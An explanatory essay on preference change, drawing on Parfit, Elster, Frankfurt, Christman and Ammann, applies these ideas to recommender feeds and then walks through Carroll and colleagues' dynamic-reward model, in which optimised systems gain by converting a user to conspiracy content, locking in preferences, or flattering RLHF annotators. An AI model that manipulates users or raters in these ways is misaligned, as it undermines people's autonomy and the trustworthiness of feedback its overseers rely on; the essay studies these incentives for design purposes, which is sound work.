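All these problems arise because preferences set the standard, so one response is to use a different standard. Hedonists hold that the best life for a person is the happiest one. They would ask whether Ines enjoyed her year of thrillers more than she would have enjoyed a mixture, and ignore what either Ines thinks of the other's films.

Hedonism doesn't avoid preferences entirely. Parfit points out that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and solving a problem have no distinctive feeling in common. He thinks they are alike in that people want these experiences while having them. If that is what pleasure is, Ines's new preferences help determine how pleasant her year was, and a system could still make her life better by making her easier to please. Hedonism also implies that deceiving her does her no harm if she never finds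 out and feels no worse.

According to objective-list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of possible goods include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of beauty. His examples of possible evils include being deceived and manipulated. These theories can explain why education is good for the boy who learns to love novels, since he gains something worthwhile even if he didn't want it. They can also count a change as bad for someone even if it leaves that person perfectly content.

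But somebody has to write the list, and a company that used it to train a recommender would be deciding what is good for millions of people who might reasonably disagree. It is also hard to see how knowledge or beauty benefits someone who takes no interest in it. Parfit mentions a compromise, on which the best thing for people is to do worthwhile things that they strongly want to do.

Neither the list nor the compromise would help much in Ines's case. If thrillers and documentaries are equally worthwhile, we need something else to decide between them. Bykvist notes that theories combining objective value with personal endorsement may use preferences to break such ties. But Ines's preferences have changed, so we would still have to decide which ones to use.

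### When a change is not a harm

Suppose that Ines's taste moves from westerns to thrillers and everything else in her life stays the same. She enjoys the thrillers exactly as much as she would have enjoyed the westerns, and both before and after the change she only wants to watch whatever she will enjoy. She is then no worse off by her earlier preferences, by her later ones, by an average of the two, by how each life suits the person leading it, or by how pleasant that life is. She is also no worse off by an objective list if the two genres are equally worthwhile. So a preference change is not a harm merely because it is a change. Anyone who says that a particular change harmed her needs a theory of welfare on which it left her worse off.

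They could argue instead that the service wronged Ines, whether or not it made her worse off. If the nobleman's wife revokes the document, her husband may be happier for the rest of his life, but she will have broken her word to the young man she married. A service that secretly reshaped Ines's tastes might wrong her too, depending on how it did so. Other people may also have a complaint. If the nobleman keeps his estates, the peasants go without the land, regardless of whether his younger or older self is right about what was good for him.

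## Elster's fox: which ways of changing a preference are legitimate

Philosophers have argued for decades about which ways of acquiring a preference are acceptable, and much of the argument starts from a fable. In La Fontaine's version, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis. He can't reach them, so he says they are too green and fit only for louts.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive when someone forms it by adjusting, usually without noticing, to what is available. In the title chapter, he uses the fox to challenge utilitarians. If we judge the fox's welfare by what he wants, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them.

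Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, adds that if people's preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so aiming to satisfy them wouldn't help us decide what to do. A recommender scored on satisfaction has the same problem if its users come to like whatever it shows them. Holton also notices that the fable isn't a pure case of preference change, because a fox who calls ripe grapes sour has a false belief about them. In a pure case, he would know that they were sweet and no longer want them.

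### Adapting and planning

People also fit their wants to their circumstances on purpose. A runner with a ruined knee might try to learn to love swimming. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it, although he warns that people can remake themselves only so far. The fox, however, didn't plan his change of preference, which happened, in Elster's phrase, behind his back.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, shows that this contrast is hard to state precisely. Elster describes the fox's change as purely causal, but the runner's change has causes too. If the fox's change is suspect because it is unconscious, then hunger and sleepiness should be suspect too, since we seldom bring them on deliberately. Elster also says that a drive shapes the fox's preferences, whereas meta-preferences shape the planner's. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher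 Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no disobedient wants. If this wish leads her to suppress her reluctance, a meta-preference has shaped her preferences, but few people would say she has become freer.

Colburn proposes that an influence is objectionable when it is covert, meaning that it can explain someone's preference only while that person is unaware of it. The fox could not keep believing the grapes were sour if he knew his only reason was that he couldn't reach them. In another case, which Colburn borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience wants ice cream in the interval. People who find out about the trick may still want some, but they will then either have reasons of their own or feel the desire as an unwelcome craving. Hunger is different, because we can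 know why we are hungry and still be hungry. Colburn thinks covert influence undermines autonomy because the people it affects are not deciding for themselves what is valuable.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replied that Colburn had failed to show that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. Good preferences can have covert origins. A boy may take up the piano out of a jealousy of his sister that he could never admit to himself, and end up loving music. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that the fault lies in the preferences themselves, and that only character planning leaves a person with preferences that fit together. The fox, for example, presumably still likes ripe grapes in general but not these.

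A feed seldom puts anything out of reach the way the trellis does the grapes, so most of its effects on taste are not adaptive preferences in Elster's strict sense. But like adaptive preferences, they can happen without people noticing. Suppose Ines installs a short-video app to watch cooking clips. One evening she watches all of a video in which a man berates a waiter, and the feed offers her a few more like it. Six months later she spends an hour a night watching people denounce rude customers, reckless cyclists and greedy landlords, and she would choose these videos over cooking clips even from a neutral menu. All the videos are genuine. Nobody at the company wanted to make her angry, and the ranking system only showed her what people with similar histories had kept watching.

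### Wanting to want it

Harry Frankfurt, whose 1971 paper started much of the modern debate, distinguished between what people want and what they want to want. His best-known example is an addict who wants the drug and takes it but wishes he didn't want it. Frankfurt describes him as a bystander to the forces that move him. Used as a test, this distinction makes Ines's new taste legitimate if she endorses it, but not if she closes the app every night wishing she didn't enjoy those videos so much.

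Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, base their account of recommenders on this kind of endorsement. They object to Carroll and colleagues' penalty for preferences that drift from what a random feed would produce, because it treats welcome and unwelcome shifts alike. They add that failing to change someone's preferences can also be a fault. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, and a food service that kept mushrooms away from him would trap him in a preference he doesn't want.

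User feedback contains little information about endorsement. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) imagines stopping on a video for twelve seconds. He might enjoy such videos and want more, or he might find this one eye-catching but think they are all a waste of time. He might be watching because he hates it, or his spouse might have started talking to him. The recommender receives the same data in every case. Brown also cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. 78% set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks, without being rewarded for it, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. Many people evidently don't endorse how much they use their phones, though the experiment measured how long people used their phones rather than their tastes.

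The endorsement test works well for people like the unhappy addict, but much less well if the system has changed what people endorse. After six months of commentators telling her that decent people are furious, Ines may be proud of her anger and pity her old self for watching cooking clips. She would then resemble Friedman's obedient wife. We could ask whether she endorses her own endorsement, but the feed could have shaped that attitude too. We could instead ask whether Ines would have endorsed the change when she first installed the app. That would avoid the problem, but it would give her earlier self the same veto that caused problems in the nobleman's case.

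Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could first change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with apparent permission. They think meta-preferences would be harder to change because they are more stable. A fast-food restaurant on the corner may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't change their wish to be healthy. Nobody knows how stable meta-preferences would remain under the influence of a system that reaches people every day for years.

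### Learning how it happened

John Christman's test considers the history of a preference as well as the person's present attitude to it. In his 2009 version, a trait is not autonomous if the person would feel alienated from it after thinking carefully about it in light of how they acquired it. Feeling alienated means feeling and judging that the trait has no place in an acceptable story of their life. The reflection must also be free of anything that would distort it.

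To apply this test to Ines, the company could show her how her feed changed. Outrage videos made up 2% of it in March and 60% in September, and the system added more because people like her stayed longer when it did. If she isn't bothered and says everyone develops interests this way, the taste is her own by Christman's standard. If she instead feels manipulated and can no longer enjoy the videos in the same way, the taste fails the test, even if she was enthusiastic about them the day before.

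This improves on asking only whether she approves, since she might no longer be proud of her anger after seeing the record. But she might stay proud because she has learned from the feed to see every criticism as an attack by the complacent, and so dismisses the record too. Christman would say that her reflection is distorted, but to show this we would need an independent way to tell distortion from a sincere change of outlook.

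The person also needs to know the true history of the preference, which recommenders rarely supply. In one of Brown's examples, Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim, keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and reacts by seeing less of her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because of her neighbourhood. Brown notes that even the engineers seldom know which categories a recommender has constructed, so a company that wanted to run Christman's test might have no reliable history to show anyone.

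Two people with identical histories could also react differently because one minds such things more. The test is therefore better for judging whether a taste is someone's own than whether the company treated that person properly.

### Being able to turn back

In *Premise one* (2023), which opens the main argument of a series on the "value change problem", AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann defends the claim that people's values are malleable. She then argues that some changes are legitimate and others are not, depending on how they come about. She puts the most weight on how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed it, stopped it or changed its course.

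Her main examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens closely for several weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley's recommender keeps suggesting videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, although both end up loving the same music. She puts Finley's somewhere between the two. Finley had no prior interest in jazz, and the platform's commercial aims shaped the recommendations, but stopping would have been much easier for Finley than for Elsa.

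Daniel's initial preferences gave him little reason to sit through all those concerts. Ammann explains his behaviour with an idea from the philosopher Agnes Callard, who argues that people can act on a partial grasp of a value they can't yet fully appreciate. Callard's idea accounts for education better than endorsement by the earlier self does, because a student can want to learn to love novels without yet seeing what is good about them.

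Ines is in much the same position as Finley. Her case depends partly on the controls. If marking three videos as "not interested" would have brought the cooking clips back, she could have reversed the change at any time. But a control is of little use to someone who doesn't think of using it, and a gradual change in the feed may never prompt her to. Brown cites research showing that many users don't see the value of the controls they have. A monthly message that told Ines how the mix of videos had changed and let her keep it or go back would give her a real opportunity to decide.

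A reader of Ammann's series objected that someone might sensibly approve of a change they couldn't interrupt, just as they might commit to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Becoming a parent is a real example. Ammann accepted that her standard would sometimes rule out good changes, including pressing a magic button that would make everyone in the world peaceful. She still thinks that giving up the standard would risk much worse outcomes.

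Ammann also counts blocking legitimate change as a harm, at least in some circumstances. A feed that served Daniel only music he already liked would make him less likely ever to come to love jazz. This matters for recommendations that widen people's tastes. Brown discusses the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. She hadn't gone looking for this, so if we considered only how the process began, it would seem no more self-directed than Finley's. But Brown stresses that she didn't simply defer to the recommendations. They prompted her to ask a question, which she then answered for herself. A good recommendation can start the process without any effort from the user and still leave the rest to them, whereas Ines's feed never gave her anything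 to decide.

### Manipulation, intended or not

Another approach is to judge the means of influence. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits their cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. The team wrote these definitions for AI-generated text, but they can be applied to a feed.

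Whether anyone manipulated Ines depends on whether manipulation has to be intentional. Ashton and Franklin describe it as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences, whether or not the change is hidden. By that description, nobody manipulated her. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by AI outputs only in terms of what the outputs are likely to do and how they do it, so unintended influence can qualify. Their definition is more useful for judging training, which can produce influence that no engineer planned. A rule against deliberate manipulation would exempt nearly everything a recommender learns to do. Intention is more relevant to deciding how much to blame the company.

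It is also unclear whether Ines's feed manipulated her even in this wider sense. No single video deceived her, though a selection can mislead even when every item in it is true, and El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of persuasion that concern them. If Ines sees forty reckless cyclists a week, she will probably overestimate how many there are. But if she knows that most cyclists are careful and just enjoys watching the bad ones get told off, the selection has not misled her.

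The videos hold her attention by provoking anger, and El-Sayed and colleagues count stimulating negative emotions as a manipulative strategy. But a cooking clip also holds her attention by triggering an automatic response when the butter starts to sizzle, and anger about a greedy landlord may be justified. The feed would be exploiting her if it got her to act against her own judgement, for instance by keeping her watching at one in the morning when she had decided to stop at eleven. If she has accurate beliefs, watches about as much as she means to and could easily change the mix of videos, gradual exposure has given her a new taste without manipulating her. People acquire many of their tastes this way, from their families or local radio.

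El-Sayed and colleagues use this distinction to separate process harm, which comes from how the persuasion works, from outcome harm, which comes from what it leads to. Rational persuasion does no process harm, but its outcome can still be harmful, as when an AI gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and they develop an eating disorder. Manipulation always involves some process harm, whatever the outcome. They focus on process partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Advice to count calories can help one person reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already too thin. They also argue that people agree more about the wrongness of manipulation than about which outcomes are bad. People probably do agree that manipulation is wrong, but they agree less about what counts as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are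 hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session.

### What is worth wanting

All these tests leave open whether the new preference is any good, which is the main issue in substantive tests. Martha Nussbaum developed hers in response to women who had so little that they expected nothing better and accepted poor food or a violent husband as a woman's lot. She argued that their contentment doesn't show that they are doing well. She listed central capabilities that a just society should secure for everyone, including bodily health, practical reason, friendship with others and an emotional life not blighted by fear. People remain free not to use these capabilities, as when someone who has food chooses to fast.

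Serene Khader's test picks out preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that they would probably give up if they could examine them in better conditions. She doesn't assume that people with such preferences lack autonomy. A woman who eats last so that her husband won't throw her out may be reasoning well about a bad situation.

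By these standards, Ines's hour of outrage is probably acceptable. An unedifying hobby is compatible with a flourishing life, and she still has her health, her friends and the ability to think for herself. It would no longer be acceptable if she came to distrust everyone she met and stopped seeing people. Substantive tests could then identify a problem that the other tests miss, because under them her sincere approval of her new life would not be decisive. But they are little help in judging most of the changes recommenders make to people's tastes, since hardly any change from one genre to another threatens basic flourishing.

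### Who decides

Any of these tests could lead a company or a regulator to tell users that some of their preferences don't count. Anti-paternalists object that nobody has the standing to do this. They would say that Ines is an adult who likes her videos, and that an engineer who considers them beneath her has no business taking them away. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, acknowledges a common complaint that the concept of an adaptive preference disrespects the people it is applied to. She replies that we can set requirements for the options a person has, rather than for the one she prefers. For Ines, this would mean making sure she had decent alternatives and leaving the choice to her.

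Defenders of process tests similarly reply that they judge the method, not the result. We can condemn ballot stuffing without having an opinion about the winner. Likewise, Ammann can object to what the cult did to Elsa without deciding whether jazz is worth loving. A rule against exploiting tired viewers would apply equally to a feed that produced fans of outrage videos and one that produced fans of Ingmar Bergman.

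This reply is strong, but applying a process test still requires someone to judge which influences corrupt a decision and which merely inform it. A company that treats calm as the mark of a good decision takes a side on this question. Many theorists trust the preferences people would have after calm reflection with full information, but Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge at the most emotional moments of their lives.

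The company could reduce the problem by letting users set the rules. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking people which ways of changing their preferences they would accept, and compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's contents before they watch it. Ines might be happy for the feed to broaden her cooking but not to exploit her temper. This would leave the judgement with her, though the company would have to ask before the feed had much influence on her answer. It would also need to predict how a recommendation will affect her, and the effect of any one video is likely to be too small to ask about.

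Leaving the ranking system as it is isn't neutral either, because it already promotes some videos over others, and someone at the company chose the score it is built to raise. An objection to paternalism is strongest against a company that would take videos away from Ines because it disapproves of them, and much weaker against one that stops using her tiredness to choose for her.

### Wronged but no worse off

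Philosophers of law discuss a man who lets himself into a stranger's house, naps in the bed and leaves everything as he found it. The owner never finds out and loses nothing, yet most people think the man has wronged the owner, because the owner had the right to decide who could come in.

The same could be true of Ines's harmless move from westerns to thrillers. In one version, a friend lent her a box of thrillers and told her why he loved them. In the other, her film service discovered that after eleven at night she will watch whatever starts playing, and used those hours to get her into thrillers because they cost less to license. She ends up with the same taste and enjoyment in both versions. In the second, though, the service bypassed her judgement for its own benefit, on a matter that was hers to decide, and the fact that she now likes thrillers doesn't excuse that.

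El-Sayed and colleagues report that philosophers commonly regard manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against an action in itself but can be outweighed by other considerations. They describe damage to a person's autonomy as a harm, though it isn't one on every theory of welfare. Ines's complaint is about how the service treated her, so it doesn't depend on which theory of welfare is right. For the same reason, it would still stand even if a rival service would have done the same thing to her.

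Strict utilitarians will still deny that there is any wrong here, because they think an act that leaves everyone as well off as any alternative can't be wrong. They would have to say the same about the man who took the nap. It is also awkward to speak of a wrong when nobody intended one, since a ranking system can't wrong anyone and its engineers may not have known what it had learned. The best comparison is probably with negligence. A company that knows its system exploits tired viewers, or would know if it took reasonable care to check, becomes responsible for letting this continue.

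Such a wrong may be minor, and a good purpose will sometimes justify it. If the service used Ines's late-night passivity to end autoplay at midnight, few people would object. But a company that wanted to avoid wronging her could not rely on measures of her satisfaction, because these would be the same whether the thrillers came from her friend or from the late-night scheme. It would have to examine how its system had changed her taste.

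## A viewer drawn into conspiracy content: eight objectives for a system that can change its user

Developers train a system to maximise a score, and if the system can change its user, they have to decide which version of the user does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding in the same 2024 paper as the example of Alice and her diet. They found that each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system will often do nothing.

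### A scorer who can change

The usual mathematical model for this kind of training is a Markov decision process. The world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a score. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total score over a horizon of H steps. The reward function stays the same throughout.

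Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible states of mind of the person, each written θ
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the points that a person in state of mind θ would give

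T covers the person as well as the world, so an action can change the state of mind in which the person scores the next action. A person in state of mind θ can also score things that happen while they are in a different one, as when a sober man judges his drunken decisions.

θ is broader than a preference, since it includes beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how someone scores an action. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief, or being full after breakfast, shouldn't really count as a change in what someone wants. But they argue that current methods of learning from human feedback can't reliably separate these things.

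The paper proves that the problem can always be turned back into an ordinary decision process with one fixed reward function, provided that the state includes both the person's state of mind and the history of what has happened. But the proof assumes a rule that scores whole histories, so someone must already have decided whose scores to use.

### Converting Bob

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content makes him a conspiracy theorist immediately, and he remains one for as long as it keeps coming. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. The two versions of Bob give these scores:

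| | Conspiracy content | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Converted Bob | +100 | −100 |

The values for doing nothing come from another example in the paper, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

Suppose the system adds up the scores that Bob gives at each moment, an objective called real-time reward:

U = Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The original Bob scores the first conspiracy video at −100. By the next step he has become a believer, and he scores the second at +100.

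| Number of steps | Conspiracy content at every step | Doing nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

Over a horizon of H steps, conversion yields 100H − 200 and doing nothing yields 10H, so conversion yields more when H is at least three. The threshold would still be three if doing nothing were worth 0 to the original Bob instead of 10. A system with a horizon of three or more steps will therefore convert him, although the original Bob would want it never to do so.

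A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off with 200 points than with 40. This assumes that a point from the convert is worth as much as a point from the original Bob, and Bykvist's method had the same problem. If we divide all the convert's scores by twenty, he still wants his videos every time, but each is worth only 5 points and converting him is never worthwhile. Letting each Bob adjust his scores to protect his interests wouldn't help either. The original Bob could lower his −100 far enough to prevent the conversion, the convert could raise his +100 in response, and neither would ever have a reason to stop.

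Maximizing real-time reward can also lead a system to influence someone even when all of that person's selves would prefer to be left alone. In another of the paper's examples, a person initially gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Once influenced, they give 25 points for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. The influenced self still prefers to be left alone, but gives higher scores for everything. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15 points, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A company that trained on star ratings could have this problem if its system found a way to make users rate everything more generously.

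### The eight objectives

The table shows the best-scoring policy for Bob under each objective, assuming the system plans at least three steps unless the objective is short-sighted. The "converted Bob" column applies the same scores to a Bob who is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts.

| Objective | Who scores each step | Original Bob | Converted Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
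| Real-time | The person at that moment | Convert him | Keep him converted | Rewards changes that raise later scores |
| Final | The person at the end | Convert him | Keep him converted | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person at the start | Do nothing | Keep him converted | Locks people in |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the system | Do nothing | Show one more video, then stop | Can't aim at anything better than the natural course |
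| Constrained | The person at that moment, but the system may not alter how their scoring would naturally develop | Do nothing | Do nothing | Rules out welcome influence too |
| Short-sighted | The person now, for the next step only | Do nothing | Keep him converted | Misses later costs and is less capable |
| Privileged | One chosen self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Someone has to choose |
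| ParetoUD | Every self the person could reach | Do nothing | Do nothing | One self can block everything |

Showing the original Bob the same four conspiracy videos earns 200 points under the real-time objective, 400 under the final one and −400 under the initial one. Under the final objective, the system gains by converting Bob even with a horizon of one step, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts. The usual argument for asking people at the end is that they understand their experiences better in retrospect. They often do, but the argument assumes that the system hasn't interfered with their judgement in the meantime.

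The natural-shifts objective is close to the 2022 penalty, which compared users with what they would have become under a random feed. Left alone, the converted Bob would return to his original outlook after one step, so the objective scores the first step by the convert's preferences and the rest by the original Bob's. The best four-step plan is to show him one last conspiracy video and then stop, for 100 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 130 points. But if the system replans at every step from Bob's current outlook, each new plan will start with one last video, so the system will never stop showing them.

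A privileged self could be Bob as he would be if he were calm, fully informed and unbiased. But nobody can interview that version of Bob, and a developer who guesses his views is making the value judgement that the formula was supposed to settle.

### Lock-in

The initial objective protects whatever preferences Bob has when the system learns them, even if he is already a convert. In that case, every conspiracy video counts as +100 from then on. Suppose he later loses interest after a long talk with his sister. He would now score a conspiracy video at −100, but the system would still earn 100 points for it, so its best policy would be to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because the system would have kept him converted in the meantime.

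A therapy chatbot could also lock people in, though less dramatically. If it learned what a new patient wanted while he still approved of his unhealthy patterns of thought, it would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Carroll and colleagues also imagine a robot that helps someone play a cooking video game. People come to enjoy whichever task they do in the game, and this player likes delivering soup but doesn't care about putting onions in the pot. A robot trained on the player's initial preferences has an incentive to keep them away from the onions, even when adding one would help the dish, because they might develop a taste for it. A robot trained on real-time reward instead has an incentive to get them to love handling onions. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so they would then get more enjoyment from each soup. The robot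 can do this by blocking the plates until the player gives up and starts on the onions.

### The reluctant poet

An initial objective can give a system an incentive to change its user, even though it may seem that a change can't affect the scores. The paper shows this with the example of Derek, adapted from Parfit's remarks about his own youthful wish to be a poet. Derek wants most of all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but he would then find that he hated the life.

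Derek's initial preferences give a life of poetry the highest score, so the best policy is to push him into it and keep encouraging him, even though, once he is a poet, he rates each step −10. The system gets points for the poetry, not for changing his mind, but he can't live as a poet without coming to hate it.

The same problem appears in another example, in which a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. Under the initial objective, the best policy is to worry him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks the two units he originally wanted, but he rates the result −5 because he is anxious and still short of his new target. Before the system influenced him, he would have rated it 0. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is rather implausible, but an objective that ignores how people feel about the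 means used to reach their goals could reward similar behaviour elsewhere.

The natural-shifts objective also pushes Derek into poetry, because without the system he would have kept his ambition. Under the final objective, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop, apparently because he regains his admiration for poets and looks back on his career with approval. Real-time reward does not influence Derek, which Carroll and colleagues consider the right result, but it draws Bob into conspiracy content. The initial objective avoids that outcome for Bob but makes Derek miserable.

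### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues designed the constrained and ParetoUD objectives themselves. The UD in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if every reachable self rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total score when the person in state of mind θ does all the scoring. The objective selects a policy from those that pass, such that no change would make it better for one self without making it worse for another.

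ParetoUD allows some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The would-be cook prefers cooking and the would-be teacher prefers teaching, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage Taylor towards either career. ParetoUD also avoids comparing scores between selves, because it only requires each self to prefer the policy to inaction by its own standards.

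For Bob, doing nothing is the only policy that passes ParetoUD, because each conspiracy video loses 110 points by the original Bob's standards. This is welcome, but the same rule would let the boy who finds novels dull veto the lessons that would teach him to love them. Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD will often permit only inaction, and suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

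Selves that the person may never become also get a veto, because Θ contains every state of mind that some policy could produce, including policies nobody would use. If a maths tutor could make a pupil despise mathematics, the version of the pupil who despised it could veto ordinary lessons. A more capable system can produce more of these possible selves, so the rule may permit it to do less.

### Long and short horizons

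Carroll and colleagues test for influence incentives by comparing the best-scoring policies with a system that does nothing. Any difference in how the person's way of scoring develops counts as influence, so this definition doesn't distinguish incentives from side effects. If every best policy for predicting Ines's next film also narrows her taste, the objective has an influence incentive, even though it doesn't reward the narrowing itself. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses a more familiar definition, in which a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. The first, broader definition is useful for predicting what will happen to users, but less useful for finding the cause.

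The paper's main theorem says when a long horizon is enough to make influence pay under real-time reward. It covers cases with finitely many states, no element of chance and a person with two possible ways of scoring. The system can reach a point where one particular action changes the person from the original way of scoring to the other, and the change is permanent. Let r̄ be the long-run average score per step, with the person scoring each step as they are at the time. The condition is

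r̄(some policy after the change) − r̄(best policy that never makes the change) > ε

where ε is a positive number. If this holds, then for every long enough horizon, every best-scoring policy changes the person.

The proof compares a one-time loss with a gain that keeps growing. The system may lose points during the steps it takes to reach the point of influence, but after that it gains more than ε per step on average, so with enough steps the gain must exceed the loss. Bob's case differs slightly because he can return to his original outlook, but the arithmetic is similar. Converting him loses 200 points once and gains 90 per step.

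The condition is easy to meet, since it only requires that people give slightly higher scores after the change. Good changes can meet it as well as bad ones, so a music service that taught people to love jazz could qualify. The theorem doesn't establish how long the horizon must be, or whether a real system would learn the policy in training.

Shortening the horizon rules out some plans and makes others not worthwhile, but it can also make the system overlook later losses caused by influence. In the paper's clickbait example, misleading headlines raise a user's score at first but then leave the user disillusioned with all the recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user gives honest news 2 points and clickbait 3, but gives 0 to any item shown right after clickbait. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. A system that looks two steps ahead starts with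 honest news, because two honest items would earn 4 points and starting with clickbait would earn only 3. If nothing after the second step counted, it would then show clickbait, for a total of 5.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its test succeeded. But they warn that a longer horizon could also reward the system for getting users addicted, since addiction takes time. There is no general rule for which horizon is safe. In one of their artificial examples, the system benefits from influence only when the horizon is 6 to 15 steps. In another, it benefits exactly when the horizon is odd.

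It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender always picked the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. That total depends on the videos the system will show later, even though the system looks short-sighted because it makes one choice at a time. Each time engineers retrain the predictor on sessions that the latest version produced, the predictions reflect that version's later choices, and picking the video with the best prediction improves the policy again. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process reaches the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session. Real services change too much for this to happen exactly, but engineers should judge the horizon by the longest outcome in the metric, not by how many choices the system makes at once.

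### What existing training resembles

A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement is closest to the real-time objective, because each click or minute of watching comes from the user as they are at that moment. One that optimises only the next click is closest to the short-sighted objective.

RLHF is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as a step. If each word or part of a word is a step, RLHF resembles the final objective, because the annotator judges the whole answer from whatever point of view it has left them with. The model can therefore gain by flattering the annotator, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward information. If each reply is a step, standard RLHF looks short-sighted, because it scores one reply at a time. Training on the sum of a user's thumbs-up ratings, collected after every reply in a conversation, would resemble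 the real-time objective. Training on a single rating at the end of the conversation would resemble the final one.

These comparisons rest on large simplifications, which the paper sets out in an appendix. They assume that the system has enough information to identify each person's state of mind, that people in the same state of mind score things alike and change in the same ways, and that training covers all the kinds of people who will later use the system. The comparison with the final objective also assumes that every annotator starts each answer in the same frame of mind and forms an opinion word by word. That stretches the idea of preference change, because being impressed by an answer for thirty seconds isn't the same as acquiring a lasting preference. When the raters aren't the users, the incentive is to influence the raters.

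If these assumptions fail, the reward model learns a blend of many people in many states of mind. Carroll and colleagues compare this blend to a privileged self who may not correspond to anyone, and think it unlikely that it would happen to balance people's different selves correctly. That is plausible, and it makes the eight objectives more useful for showing what could go wrong with a training method than for predicting what a particular chatbot will do. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes a later experiment that looks for such behaviour directly by training a model to get thumbs-up ratings from users.

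Other work studies influence on beliefs separately from influence on preferences. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines RLHF when raters see only part of what happened. Part of Bob's case may belong here, since people usually become conspiracy theorists by coming to believe false things. A designer could score every step by how Bob would judge it if his beliefs were accurate, which might protect him without a theory of changing preferences. This approach wouldn't help Derek, who could know everything about his life as a poet and still hate it.

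### The same numbers with a different story

The scores for doing nothing come from an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she scores a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. A nudge gives her energy, and she then scores nudges +100 and being left alone −100. Bob's scores and the effects of the actions in his example are the same.

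Many people would say that the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana to get moving. No objective that depends only on mathematical structure can do both, because the two problems have the same structure. Any rule that stops the system from converting Bob also stops it from nudging Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a right answer, a developer may be unable to derive it from the formal description.

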